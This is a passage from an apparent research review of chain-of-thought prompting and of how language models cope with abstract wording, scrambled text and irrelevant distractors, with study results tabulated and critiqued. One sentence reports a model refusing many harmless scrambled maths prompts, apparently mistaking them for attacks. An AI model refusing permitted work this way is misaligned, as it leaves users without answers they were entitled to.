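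Cheng and colleagues also examined how Llama 3 8B processes simple problems when it answers without CoT. A language model passes its input through a series of layers. The operation, such as addition, became identifiable at about layer 13 or 14 and the numbers at layers 15 and 16. The model calculated the result from about layer 18. The researchers then took the model's internal state from a problem whose answer was x − y and inserted it while the model was processing a problem whose answer was 5 + 3. The model shifted towards answering 2, as if the problem had been 5 − 3.

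The model had therefore formed a representation of subtraction that worked with either letters or numbers, without writing any steps. But these problems had only one or two steps. They also used single letters, which are common in mathematics, and a random string such as u8jzPde0Ig may be harder for the model to handle.

### Which tasks gain from CoT

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a much wider survey, *To CoT or not to CoT?* They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared CoT with direct prompting, in 1,218 experiments. CoT raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without it.

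In tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on the math benchmark GSM8K but made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

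To find out why, Sprague and colleagues had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a Python program. A model then answered directly from the plan, worked through it step by step, or handed it to a separate program to run. Having a plan accounted for little of the gain from CoT. Working through the plan step by step usually gave better answers than answering directly, and running it with a separate program gave better answers still. The researchers describe CoT as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to the programs that run these plans.

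Rewording a multi-step problem in abstract terms doesn't remove its steps, so CoT should still raise accuracy. We can't tell from these averages whether CoT also reduces the drop in accuracy that abstraction causes, because they don't separate original problems from altered ones.

Telling a model to think step by step helps less with newer models. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that models without special reasoning training improved modestly on average but gave more variable answers. Reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer. Sprague and colleagues note that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already write out steps by default when given a reasoning problem, which is one likely reason for the small gains. Because CoT prompting makes answers more variable, it is also more important for robustness tests that use it to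 count how many answers change between identical runs.

### When a problem departs from the worked examples

Worked examples could help a model solve unfamiliar problems if it learned a general procedure from them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, using Blocksworld with its usual wording. In their simplest problems, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The examples showed how to build stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems required stacks of 3 to 20. The table gives the accuracy of three models on 261 of these problems, with the most general prompts first.

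| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Examples that justify each action, a method for any planning problem | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Examples that put every block on the table and then rebuild, a method for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Examples that build one stack from blocks on the table | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

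In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, the two most general prompts made little difference or did harm. The other prompts helped, but their gains faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that only the most specific prompt brings a large improvement. The prompt giving a method for any Blocksworld problem raised GPT-4's accuracy from 3.8% to 51.3%, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it than with the specialised prompt.

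GPT-4-Turbo showed similar limits when asked to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "Craig Alice" gives "ge". Examples with reasoning raised its accuracy from 10% to 51%, but the gain shrank as the lists got longer. On longer lists, its replies still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Examples with incorrect reasoning raised accuracy almost as much, to 48%, which suggests that the model was partly copying the form of a solution.

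However, the examples also helped with an invented rule, under which a word's place in the list decides which of its letters to take, so the third word gives its third letter. Accuracy rose from 1.8% to 26%. The model had probably seen few such problems in training, so it must have learned something about the procedure from the prompt.

CoT might fail on long problems because small errors accumulate. Stechly and colleagues argue against this explanation for arithmetic, because GPT-4-Turbo and four other models correctly answered all 118 one-step sums that could occur in the test, yet CoT still did not generalize to long expressions. But the models answered each sum by itself, whereas in a long expression a model also has to copy the remaining terms and find the next part to simplify. Errors in those steps could still accumulate.

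These experiments varied the length and rules of a problem rather than the familiarity of its words, but a similar problem could arise in tests of semantic abstraction. If the worked examples use ordinary words and the problem uses random strings, that mismatch could cause part of any drop in accuracy. A researcher can check by repeating the test with worked examples that also use random strings.

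### Is the reasoning a mirage?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, make the broader claim that CoT works on problems that resemble a model's training data but becomes fragile as problems differ more from that data. They trained models from scratch on short strings of letters, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the models learned to write the intermediate string as a reasoning step.

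The models solved every problem that used a combination of operations from their training. In one test, training covered every combination except moving the first letter to the end twice. The models wrote the correct intermediate step for that combination every time but reached the correct answer in only 0.01% of cases. When an operation was entirely new, they solved none of the problems.

Models that had learned the two operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order made the opposite mistake. They always wrote the steps in the order they had learned, which was wrong, but always reached the correct answer because APPLE becomes CCYRN in either order. A correct answer therefore does not guarantee that the written reasoning was correct.

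Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse a model can do on new problems. Loss is a measure of error that runs from 0 to some maximum B. The distance Δ between the training and test problems is 0 if the two have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For a model trained on n examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

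The middle term grows as the test problems move away from the training data. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, so the loss itself may not rise. When Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, which the loss can never exceed anyway. Newly generated random strings almost never appear in the training data, so Δ is close to 1 for problems written with them, and the formula is then compatible with any accuracy.

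The experiments are stronger evidence than the formula, but they used models very different from commercial ones. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and were trained on almost nothing except these string operations. The difference in size matters less, because Zhao and colleagues report the same trend in larger models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B. The narrow training matters more, because a model trained on only two operations has had little chance to learn how operations combine in general, whereas a commercial model has been trained on a vast number of procedures. Adding a tiny share of the missing problems to the training data, about 0.015%, was also enough for the models to generalise quickly.

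Researchers have also studied existing language models using shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) relies on the fact that some shifts are much more common on the internet than others. Forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and tutorials often use shifts of 1 and 3. A model that only worked through the steps should do no better on a shift of 13 than on a shift of 12, while a model that only recalled what it had seen should fail on most of the less common shifts. Because the correct answer can be any string, the researchers could also test whether models do better when the decoded text is more probable.

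"Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought" identifies three influences on accuracy with CoT: the probability of the answer, memorisation, and step-by-step reasoning that is real but prone to error. CoT can therefore involve both reasoning and recall. A preference for probable answers could especially harm accuracy with semantic abstraction, since a familiar word is nearly always more probable than a random string.

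### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

Language models do some tasks better without written reasoning. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks among those where thinking in words makes people do worse. In one task, a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters. The model sees 15 strings that follow the rules and judges whether another string does. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Over 4,400 problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% with direct prompting to 64.4% with CoT. Six of the seven other ordinary models also did worse with CoT, by between 1.8 and 8.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well either way.

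These strings are meaningless, so CoT can hurt performance on abstract material. But the model has to infer their pattern from examples, and the pattern is hard to put into words, whereas in Blocksworld with renamed actions, the prompt gives each action's requirements and effects. CoT may help a model follow given rules about meaningless names but interfere when the model has to infer the rules.

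Another of the tasks partly resembles a problem full of distractors. The model learns labels for ten vehicles, going through the list up to 15 times with feedback. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time, three are irrelevant to it, and the licence plate is unique to each vehicle. GPT-4o learned all the labels in an average of 2.9 passes with direct prompting but needed 12.5 with CoT. Even after 15 passes with CoT, it classified only about eight vehicles in ten correctly, the same accuracy it would get by using the 80% feature alone.

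Liu and colleagues suggest that CoT led the model to rely on this rule and give too little weight to the correct answers in the prompt. When they told the model outright to match the licence plates, it did as well with CoT as without.

CoT also lowered the accuracy of all six models tested on recognising faces, which are hard to describe precisely. CoT worked better when the relevant facts were already in words. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features, CoT raised its accuracy from 81% to 95% in cases where one apartment was clearly better. When models had to judge whether two statements contradicted each other, the effect of CoT depended on the model. On one dataset, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%.

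Liu and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected CoT to hurt performance on some of them, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often it does so in general. They drew 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' comparisons, and none had an average loss as large as the one on these tasks.

### Irrelevant text in the problem and in the examples

CoT did not prevent distraction in GSM-IC, and a later study found the same on more datasets. Song and Tavanapong (2024), in *How Much Do Prompting Methods Help LLMs on Quantitative Reasoning*, added irrelevant information to 300 problems from each of four sets of maths word problems. With CoT, the accuracy of ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) fell by more than 12% on average. Least-to-most prompting, program prompting and a method that gives the model hints did no better. Song and Tavanapong avoided much of this drop with a prompting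 method they designed to reduce the effect of the added information, and accuracy fell by only about 1.9%.

Like the GSM-IC results, these figures compare different ways of working towards a solution, so they do not show whether CoT reduced the drop relative to direct prompting. Some of the original problems also contained irrelevant information already, because one of the four sets was SVAMP. Results for newer models are mixed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *GSM-Noise* that noisy wording could harm the reasoning of open models such as Llama and Qwen, but that closed models were more robust.

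Irrelevant text can also enter a prompt through the worked examples. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) studies examples whose reasoning contains irrelevant or inaccurate thoughts. For instance, the solution about Roger's tennis balls might include the fact that tennis balls are usually yellow. Compared with clean examples, those with irrelevant thoughts lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.4% to 19.8%, and those with inaccurate thoughts lowered it by 2.2% to 40.4%.

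Shi and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence in a worked example could help, but the solution in their example did not use that sentence. The two findings are compatible if a model learns from the examples how to treat irrelevant information. It would then be more likely to leave out irrelevant details after seeing a solution that leaves out Liz's peaches, and more likely to digress after seeing one that discusses the colour of tennis balls.

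Taking a majority vote over several solutions helped most in GSM-IC but had only a limited effect with noisy examples, perhaps because a bad example causes the same mistake in many of the solutions.

Inaccurate reasoning in the examples did much less harm in Stechly and colleagues' tests, where scores were 2 points lower on coin flips and 3 points lower on joining letters than with correct examples. Their model, GPT-4-Turbo, was stronger than GPT-3.5, and either task can be explained in a short instruction. Examples probably matter more when the model needs them to work out what to do.

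### Higher accuracy, smaller drops, or both?

Cheng and colleagues report accuracy with and without CoT on original problems and on versions altered by a mild form of abstraction. In the lettered problems, they either replaced the usual x, y and z with random letters or assigned the usual letters in reverse order.

| Model and change | Direct prompting | CoT | Drop, direct | Drop, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
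| Llama 3 8B, random letters | 45.7% to 41.0% | 56.7% to 53.1% | 4.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B, reversed letters | 45.7% to 42.8% | 56.7% to 51.8% | 2.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random letters | 61.5% to 58.0% | 74.7% to 71.9% | 3.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reversed letters | 61.5% to 61.9% | 74.7% to 74.8% | none | none |

CoT raised accuracy by 9 to 14 points with every choice of letters, but it had no consistent effect on the drop, so the models were about equally robust with and without it. GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 problems, so if the four accuracies came from independent samples, the difference between two drops would have a standard error of 2 to 3 points, which is at least as large as any of the differences here.

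The typos that Zhu and colleagues tested lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on both GSM8K and PIQA. Chain-of-thought prompting made the drop larger on GSM8K and smaller on PIQA, though the PIQA difference could be due to chance.

CoT raised accuracy when a problem took several explicit steps that the model would not otherwise have written out. The only sign that it substantially reduced the harm from abstract wording or irrelevant text comes from everyday physical questions, where it barely improved accuracy when the wording was clean. None of these experiments clearly shows both benefits. CoT brought neither benefit when the model had to infer a pattern that is hard to put into words. In the maths studies, irrelevant text still distracted models that used CoT, but these studies do not show whether direct prompting would have been worse.

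Both benefits are most likely to appear in a multi-step task with clearly stated rules and meaningless names, because the names create extra work that written notes could make easier. The ordinary models of 2023 and 2024 solved so few of the disguised Blocksworld problems that there was little accuracy to compare.

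## Are models trained to reason at length more robust?

Models trained to reason at length solve far more altered problems than earlier models without that training did, as the results on disguised Blocksworld showed. Irrelevant text still lowers their accuracy, especially when it resembles the question, and it is unclear whether the reasoning itself makes them more robust. When researchers varied how much each model reasoned, more reasoning made Claude Opus 4 easier to distract on some very simple questions. It made little difference to DeepSeek R1 on the same questions and sometimes helped OpenAI's o3.

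### Three comparisons

Researchers study how reasoning affects robustness in three ways that are easy to confuse. One is to compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one. The result helps someone choose between the two models, but it doesn't show what the reasoning contributes, because the models usually also differ in size, training data and age.

Researchers can also run one model with different amounts of reasoning, by switching reasoning off or changing its budget, the number of tokens the model may use for it. The model's training is then the same in every condition, so this method comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 this way on misspelt problems, though their result could be due to chance.

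Researchers can also keep one setting, collect several answers to each question, and compare the longer answers with the shorter ones. In this comparison, length may result from errors rather than cause them. Suppose a model misreads a question three times in ten, and each misreading leads to contradictions that take another 2,000 tokens to explain away. Its longest answers will be its least accurate, but making it stop sooner would not correct any of the misreadings.

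### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

The addition problems in *Semantic Deception* show that a comparison between models can settle little. Each prompt gives a dictionary that assigns a new symbol to every digit and operator, then an addition problem written in those symbols. In one prompt, "what" means 3, "France" is the plus sign and "word" is the equals sign, so 34825 + 6071 becomes "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". The correct answer is 40,896, and a model that answers "Paris" has followed the usual meaning of the words.

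The researchers wrote the same five addition problems in several other ways and ran each prompt ten times. Each cell of the table shows the share of correct sums out of 50 answers.

| Symbols used | GPT-4o (ordinary) | o1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek V3 (ordinary) | DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Random words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
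| Words that form a statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Words that ask for a longer reply, such as a poem | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Words that ask for a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

All four models did well with meaningless strings, so semantic abstraction did little harm here. Accuracy fell when the symbols formed a misleading sentence. Some of these sentences are instructions, for example to translate the previous text into French and do nothing else, so the hardest prompts partly test whether a model follows the wrong instruction.

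*Semantic Deception* suggests that chain of thought may amplify misleading associations, because a model that repeats the words in its reasoning may pay more attention to them. Two results support this: only o1 and R1 ever answered the sentence instead of the sum, and R1 was less accurate than V3. But o1 answered the sentence in only 3 of 50 cases on the hardest prompts. If GPT-4o and o1 were equally likely to do this, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 to 0 about one time in four. o1 was also far more accurate than GPT-4o, and the most accurate model of all.

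V3 is also a poor substitute for a model without chain of thought, because it wrote out its steps in its replies. It is also uncertain whether R1 did so much worse, since its accuracy is identical to GPT-4o's in four of the five rows, which may be a copying mistake. The suggestion could still be right, but testing it would require running the same model with and without reasoning.

*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that reasoning models do worse than GPT-4o on 150 prompts that should need little thought. One group of 25 consists of convoluted questions with unnecessary details. GPT-4o succeeded on all 25, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on 10, and R1 and o3-mini on none.

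The scoring explains much of this. A reply had to fit within 1,000 tokens, which favours a model that doesn't reason at length. It also had to say that the question needed no answer, so a model that ignored the extra details and solved the problem correctly still failed. When the prompt explained what kind of reply the researchers wanted, Claude succeeded on all 25 questions and R1 on 19. Bamgbose and colleagues also designed the prompts to provoke wrong or excessive reasoning in advanced models. Their results are stronger evidence of reasoning models writing too much than of irrelevant details misleading them.

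### More reasoning in the same model

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. The simplest tasks involve counting two things. For example, the model might be told that you have a cat and a dog, and that there is a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148, and then be asked how many animals you have. The answer is always 2. Each prompt contained one to five distractors, either numerical statements like the one about the animals' weights or snippets of Python code.

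They varied the amount of reasoning by giving the models different budgets and adding phrases such as "think harder". They could switch reasoning off completely in Claude and approximated this in R1 by supplying an empty reasoning block, but OpenAI's models allowed only low, medium and high settings.

Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the numerical distractors and to about 80% with the code distractors. The questions were not tested without distractors, but distraction is by far the most likely cause of the drop, since a model is unlikely to miscount a cat and a dog just because it reasoned for longer.

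Other models behaved differently. With more reasoning, o3's accuracy stayed about the same with the numerical distractors and improved with the code, although it scored lower overall on the code questions. R1 showed no clear change with either. The requested budget only modestly affected how much the models wrote, so a larger change in reasoning might have revealed more.

In the reasoning that Gema and colleagues could read, models often started with the irrelevant details, moved towards the simple answer and then went back to the details. They also tried to use everything in the prompt. A solver who assumes that every detail matters will do this, as in the problems about small kiwis and donated loaves. A larger reasoning budget gives the model more time to find a use for the details.

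OpenAI's models had more trouble with familiar framings. One question describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but the wording resembles the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle. When a question resembled a well-known puzzle, the models tended to apply that puzzle's complicated solution. Adding irrelevant text made o3 more accurate, apparently because it hid the resemblance.

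To test distractors that look useful, one task had models predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours had by far the strongest correlation with the actual grades (0.73). As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, while Qwen3-32B improved. Showing Claude Opus 4 examples of other students with their grades largely prevented its shift away from study hours.

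Gema and colleagues were looking for failures, so these tasks can't show how often extra reasoning does harm. They also tried GSM-IC, which had distracted models in 2022, and accuracy on it stayed high as reasoning got longer.

### Longer answers from the same prompt

In the same study, the link between answer length and accuracy depended on whether the researchers or the model decided the length. Besides setting budgets, Gema and colleagues asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On counting questions with five numerical distractors, about 70% of R1's shortest answers were right, compared with about 30% of its longest. Its accuracy did not fall in this way when the researchers changed the budget.

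Ranking the answers to each question separately rules out the explanation that the long answers belonged to harder questions. But it cannot show whether writing more caused R1's errors or R1 wrote more because it had already made a mistake. The budget results favour the second explanation, but this evidence is weak because the budgets changed R1's reasoning only modestly.

The two methods also disagreed on logic puzzles, many with distracting clues, in which the solver works out who has which job or lives in which house. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered as its budget grew, but its longer answers to the same prompt were consistently worse than its shorter ones. The longest answers tried many arrangements and kept doubting steps already taken. An early mistake could easily have caused this.

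Lee and colleagues likewise report that accuracy declines as reasoning gets longer in prompts with distractors. Their test sorts five answers to each question by length, so it has the same limitation. An unusually long answer is more likely to be wrong, so length is a useful warning sign, but the test doesn't show that a shorter limit would make the model more accurate.

### Distractors that resemble the question

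Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets, covering questions about retrieved documents, difficult reasoning problems, alignment tests (including tests of bias), and tool use. Each of the 2,766 examples appeared in a clean version and in three versions that added a random document, a random conversation between a user and a chatbot, or a "hard negative", a passage a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives each model's average score on the clean version and the relative drop with each kind of added text.

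| Model | Clean average | Random document | Random conversation | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8% | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6% | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4% | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0% | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8% | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4% | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% |
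| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4% | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |

Hard negatives lowered every model's score the most, which fits the evidence from GSM-IC that text is more distracting when it resembles the task. A high clean score gave little protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest clean score but lost a larger share of it to hard negatives than R1 or gpt-oss-120b did.

Lee and colleagues averaged scores using the harmonic mean, which gives low scores much more weight and makes the drops look larger than an ordinary average would. The 80.6% drop depends heavily on one test of tool use, on which the model's score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, that model's drop is 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 29% instead of 38%.

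The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on one set of questions about retrieved documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. R1 fell more on the maths, from 76.0% to 41.4%, than on the documents, from 70.0% to 63.3%.

Some of the hard negatives may have been misleading, not just irrelevant. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that helped the model, which excluded 2.7% of the data. But a made-up passage that supports a wrong answer could pass this check, and a careful reader with no other information might believe it. This objection applies less to the random documents and conversations, which still lowered every model's average.

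In the paper's results, hard negatives sharply lowered scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for R1. With random documents or conversations, the two models scored between 84% and 90%. The paper is therefore wrong to cite the larger drops as evidence that even random text can make models misaligned.

Lee and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each distractor was to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity increased, the models wrote more reasoning and became less accurate. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the amount of added text doesn't explain the extra reasoning. The researchers think the models were checking whether the similar-looking text mattered. But the groups mix all three kinds of distractor, and the most similar ones were presumably mostly hard negatives,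 which may also differ from random text in other ways.

They also looked for signs of distraction inside the models. The models' choices of tokens became steadily less certain as hard negatives were added to the prompt, up to ten. On Gema and colleagues' counting questions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave more attention to the distractors when it answered incorrectly. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it produces the next token.) As with long answers, the extra attention may be a cause of the mistakes or a sign of them.

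Giving the models a retriever and a calculator improved their performance on clean prompts but worsened it on prompts with any of the three kinds of added text. A model can take a mistaken idea from a distractor and base its next search on it, which then brings in more irrelevant text.

The study shows that distractors harm reasoning models. It doesn't show whether reasoning makes models more or less vulnerable, because it doesn't compare reasoning models with ordinary ones or vary how much a model reasons.

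### Rewarding a model for finding the relevant text

Lee and colleagues then tried to make three of the open models more robust. Prompting rarely helped. Training on correct responses to problems with distractors usually lowered accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the models losing abilities they already had. Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward when its final answer is correct, worked better in most cases.

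Their own method, called a rationale-aware reward, adds a second reward during reasoning. The model marks information as helpful, and another model checks whether this matches the passage that is actually helpful. A model can earn the reward for a correct final answer by guessing or relying on memory, but the additional reward depends on identifying the right source.

The additional reward gave a higher average score than rewarding the answer alone in all nine combinations of model and distractor. The largest reported gain contains an error. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports an average of 55.5%, up from 35.7% before training, but the harmonic mean of the 11 listed scores is 44.7%. With that correction, the advantage over rewarding the answer alone ranges from 0.2 to 6.6 points.

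The share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell during training, which suggests that the method worked as intended. Lee and colleagues say that accuracy on clean prompts also rose, so some of the gain may reflect a generally better model rather than a smaller drop from distractors.

### Did a sentence about cats triple the errors?

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that mislead reasoning models when added to any maths problem. They searched using an ordinary model, DeepSeek V3, because reasoning models are slow and expensive to query. GPT-4o rewrote each of 1,618 problems up to 20 times, stopping if V3 got it wrong, which happened for 574 problems. Of these, 114 also misled the reasoning model R1. When people checked these 114, only about 60% still had their original meaning.

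From those, the researchers took three additions that don't refer to the problem. They are a reminder to save at least 20% of your earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175.

In one example, a coin lands heads on the first two of 12 flips, so the chance of at least 10 heads in total is 7/128. With the fact about cats added, V3 answered 7/32. In another, Kim needs $4,000 a month in revenue to pay back the cost of her shop in ten months. With the reminder about saving added, V3 answered $4,625, the revenue she would need if she saved a fifth of her profit and used the rest to pay back the cost. Some people might also read the reminder that way.

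Rajeev and colleagues then tested the additions on 225 problems and report that the additions tripled R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about 3 wrong answers to 10. Accuracy fell by 3 points, from 98.5% to 95.5%. A small increase in errors is a large multiple when a model starts with few errors, and a model that already got 40% of the problems wrong could not triple its error rate.

The tripling may also be partly due to how failures were counted. A problem counted as failed if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail. If the additions had no effect and each answer had an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, at least one of the three would be wrong 4.4% of the time. The figure expected by chance is probably lower, because errors tend to recur on the same difficult problems. But if the 1.5% is the error rate of single answers, chance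 could account for much of the reported increase.

The results for single additions are more informative. The three additions multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If these figures follow the order in which the paper introduces the additions, the fact about cats had no effect on R1 and raised the errors of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by only about a quarter, whereas the abstract claims that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The suggestion of 175 had the largest effect on R1, but it proposes an answer, so it is not irrelevant as a fact about cats is.

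The additions also lengthened some responses. With them, 16.2% of R1's responses, 9.9% of o1's and 6.0% of o3-mini's were more than twice as long as the originals. Some of these cases would have occurred anyway, because two responses to an identical prompt can differ greatly in length.

Added text can make a model's reasoning longer or shorter. The long inputs and additional tasks in *Reasoning Shift* shortened it. The distractors that lengthened reasoning were short or resembled the question. Models may reason more about text that might be relevant and less when the prompt is already long, but testing this would require varying length and resemblance separately.

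### Scrambled text and several problems at once

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed the form of competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some changes reversed the order of the words or letters. Others wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid or mixed it with a second problem, word by word or letter by letter. Two were closer to semantic abstraction. One wrapped terms, so that "number" became "2(number)", and the other replaced words with their opposites. For every change but one, the prompt explained how to recover the original. The exception added a redundant "not not", which needed no explanation.

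GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost 47% and the 7-billion-parameter OpenReasoning-Nemotron 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attacks. The refusals are failures for the user, but they are weak evidence about whether the model could have solved the problems.

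All the models handled wrappers, opposites and redundant negations fairly well. The open models struggled most when the changes broke words into separate characters, which also altered the text's tokenization. On AIME 2024, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns, while Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%, respectively. Renaming terms therefore did much less harm than scrambling their letters, at least when the prompt supplied the definitions.

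The experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because every model was a reasoning model tested at only one setting. The closed models may have done better because of their size, their training or the high reasoning effort the researchers chose for GPT-5.4 and Claude. Answers that reached the 32,000-token limit also counted as wrong. Nemotron averaged 27,000 tokens on problems written around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them, so some of its attempts probably reached the limit. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may behave differently.

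Golikov and colleagues also tested whether a model's own reasoning can act as irrelevant text. They put several unrelated, unaltered problems in one prompt, had the model solve them in order and scored only the last. By then the model had written long solutions to the earlier problems, none of which helped with the last one. All five open models, with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when it appeared alone. The closed models were less affected, though the researchers tested them only on prompts with one or four problems.

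In the open models the researchers could examine, the middle and later layers still gave between 10% and 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems and solutions. Golikov and colleagues argue that models need a way to exclude earlier working before they start a new step. The longer text could by itself explain some of the decline. Either way, a model that reasons at length has to process its own reasoning as well as the user's text.

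## Which changes to the reasoning steps or to training improve robustness?

The remedies that worked best against irrelevant text either remove it before the model solves the problem or train the model to plan its solution and write it in symbols. Simpler measures, such as majority voting or telling the model to ignore irrelevant text, can also help. So can training on distractors or rewarding a model for finding the relevant passage. The studies below all used models from 2024 or earlier, and none tested its remedy on problems written in random strings or invented words.

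### Removing irrelevant text before solving

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, built a dataset called GSMIR by adding an irrelevant sentence to GSM8K problems. They made the sentences fit the story more closely than those in GSM-IC. Some contain a whole number, ratio or percentage, and others give an opinion. In a problem about selling shirts, for example, Enrique insists that selling an average of seven a day is the best way to maximise profit.

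When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether each problem contained irrelevant information, it identified the added sentence about 73% to 75% of the time. Among problems it had solved in their original form but failed with the sentence added, it could identify the sentence in 76% of cases with direct prompting and 70% with CoT. These rates are close to the rate for the whole dataset, so the sentences the model could identify seem to have caused errors about as often as the ones it missed. However, it identified the sentences and solved the problems in separate prompts, so it may never have considered what was relevant while solving.

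Jiang and colleagues therefore separate the two tasks. In the first stage, the model splits the problem into clauses, judges whether each is irrelevant and explains why. In the second stage, it rewrites the problem without the irrelevant part. The model can then solve the rewritten problem with any type of prompt. The table shows accuracy for two versions of GPT-3.5.

| Model and prompt | Original | Sentence added | Sentence added, with instruction to ignore | Sentence added, then filtered |
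|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, direct | 21.8% | 14.9% | 11.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, CoT | 79.3% | 50.2% | 48.4% | 74.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, direct | 29.4% | 18.5% | 13.8% | 21.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, CoT | 77.8% | 55.2% | 43.6% | 64.8% |

With CoT, filtering recovered 85% of the lost accuracy for GPT-3.5-Turbo but only 42% for the 16k version. The instruction to ignore irrelevant information lowered accuracy in all four rows, although it had helped in GSM-IC. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the added sentences were so close to the topic that the model also ignored facts it needed.

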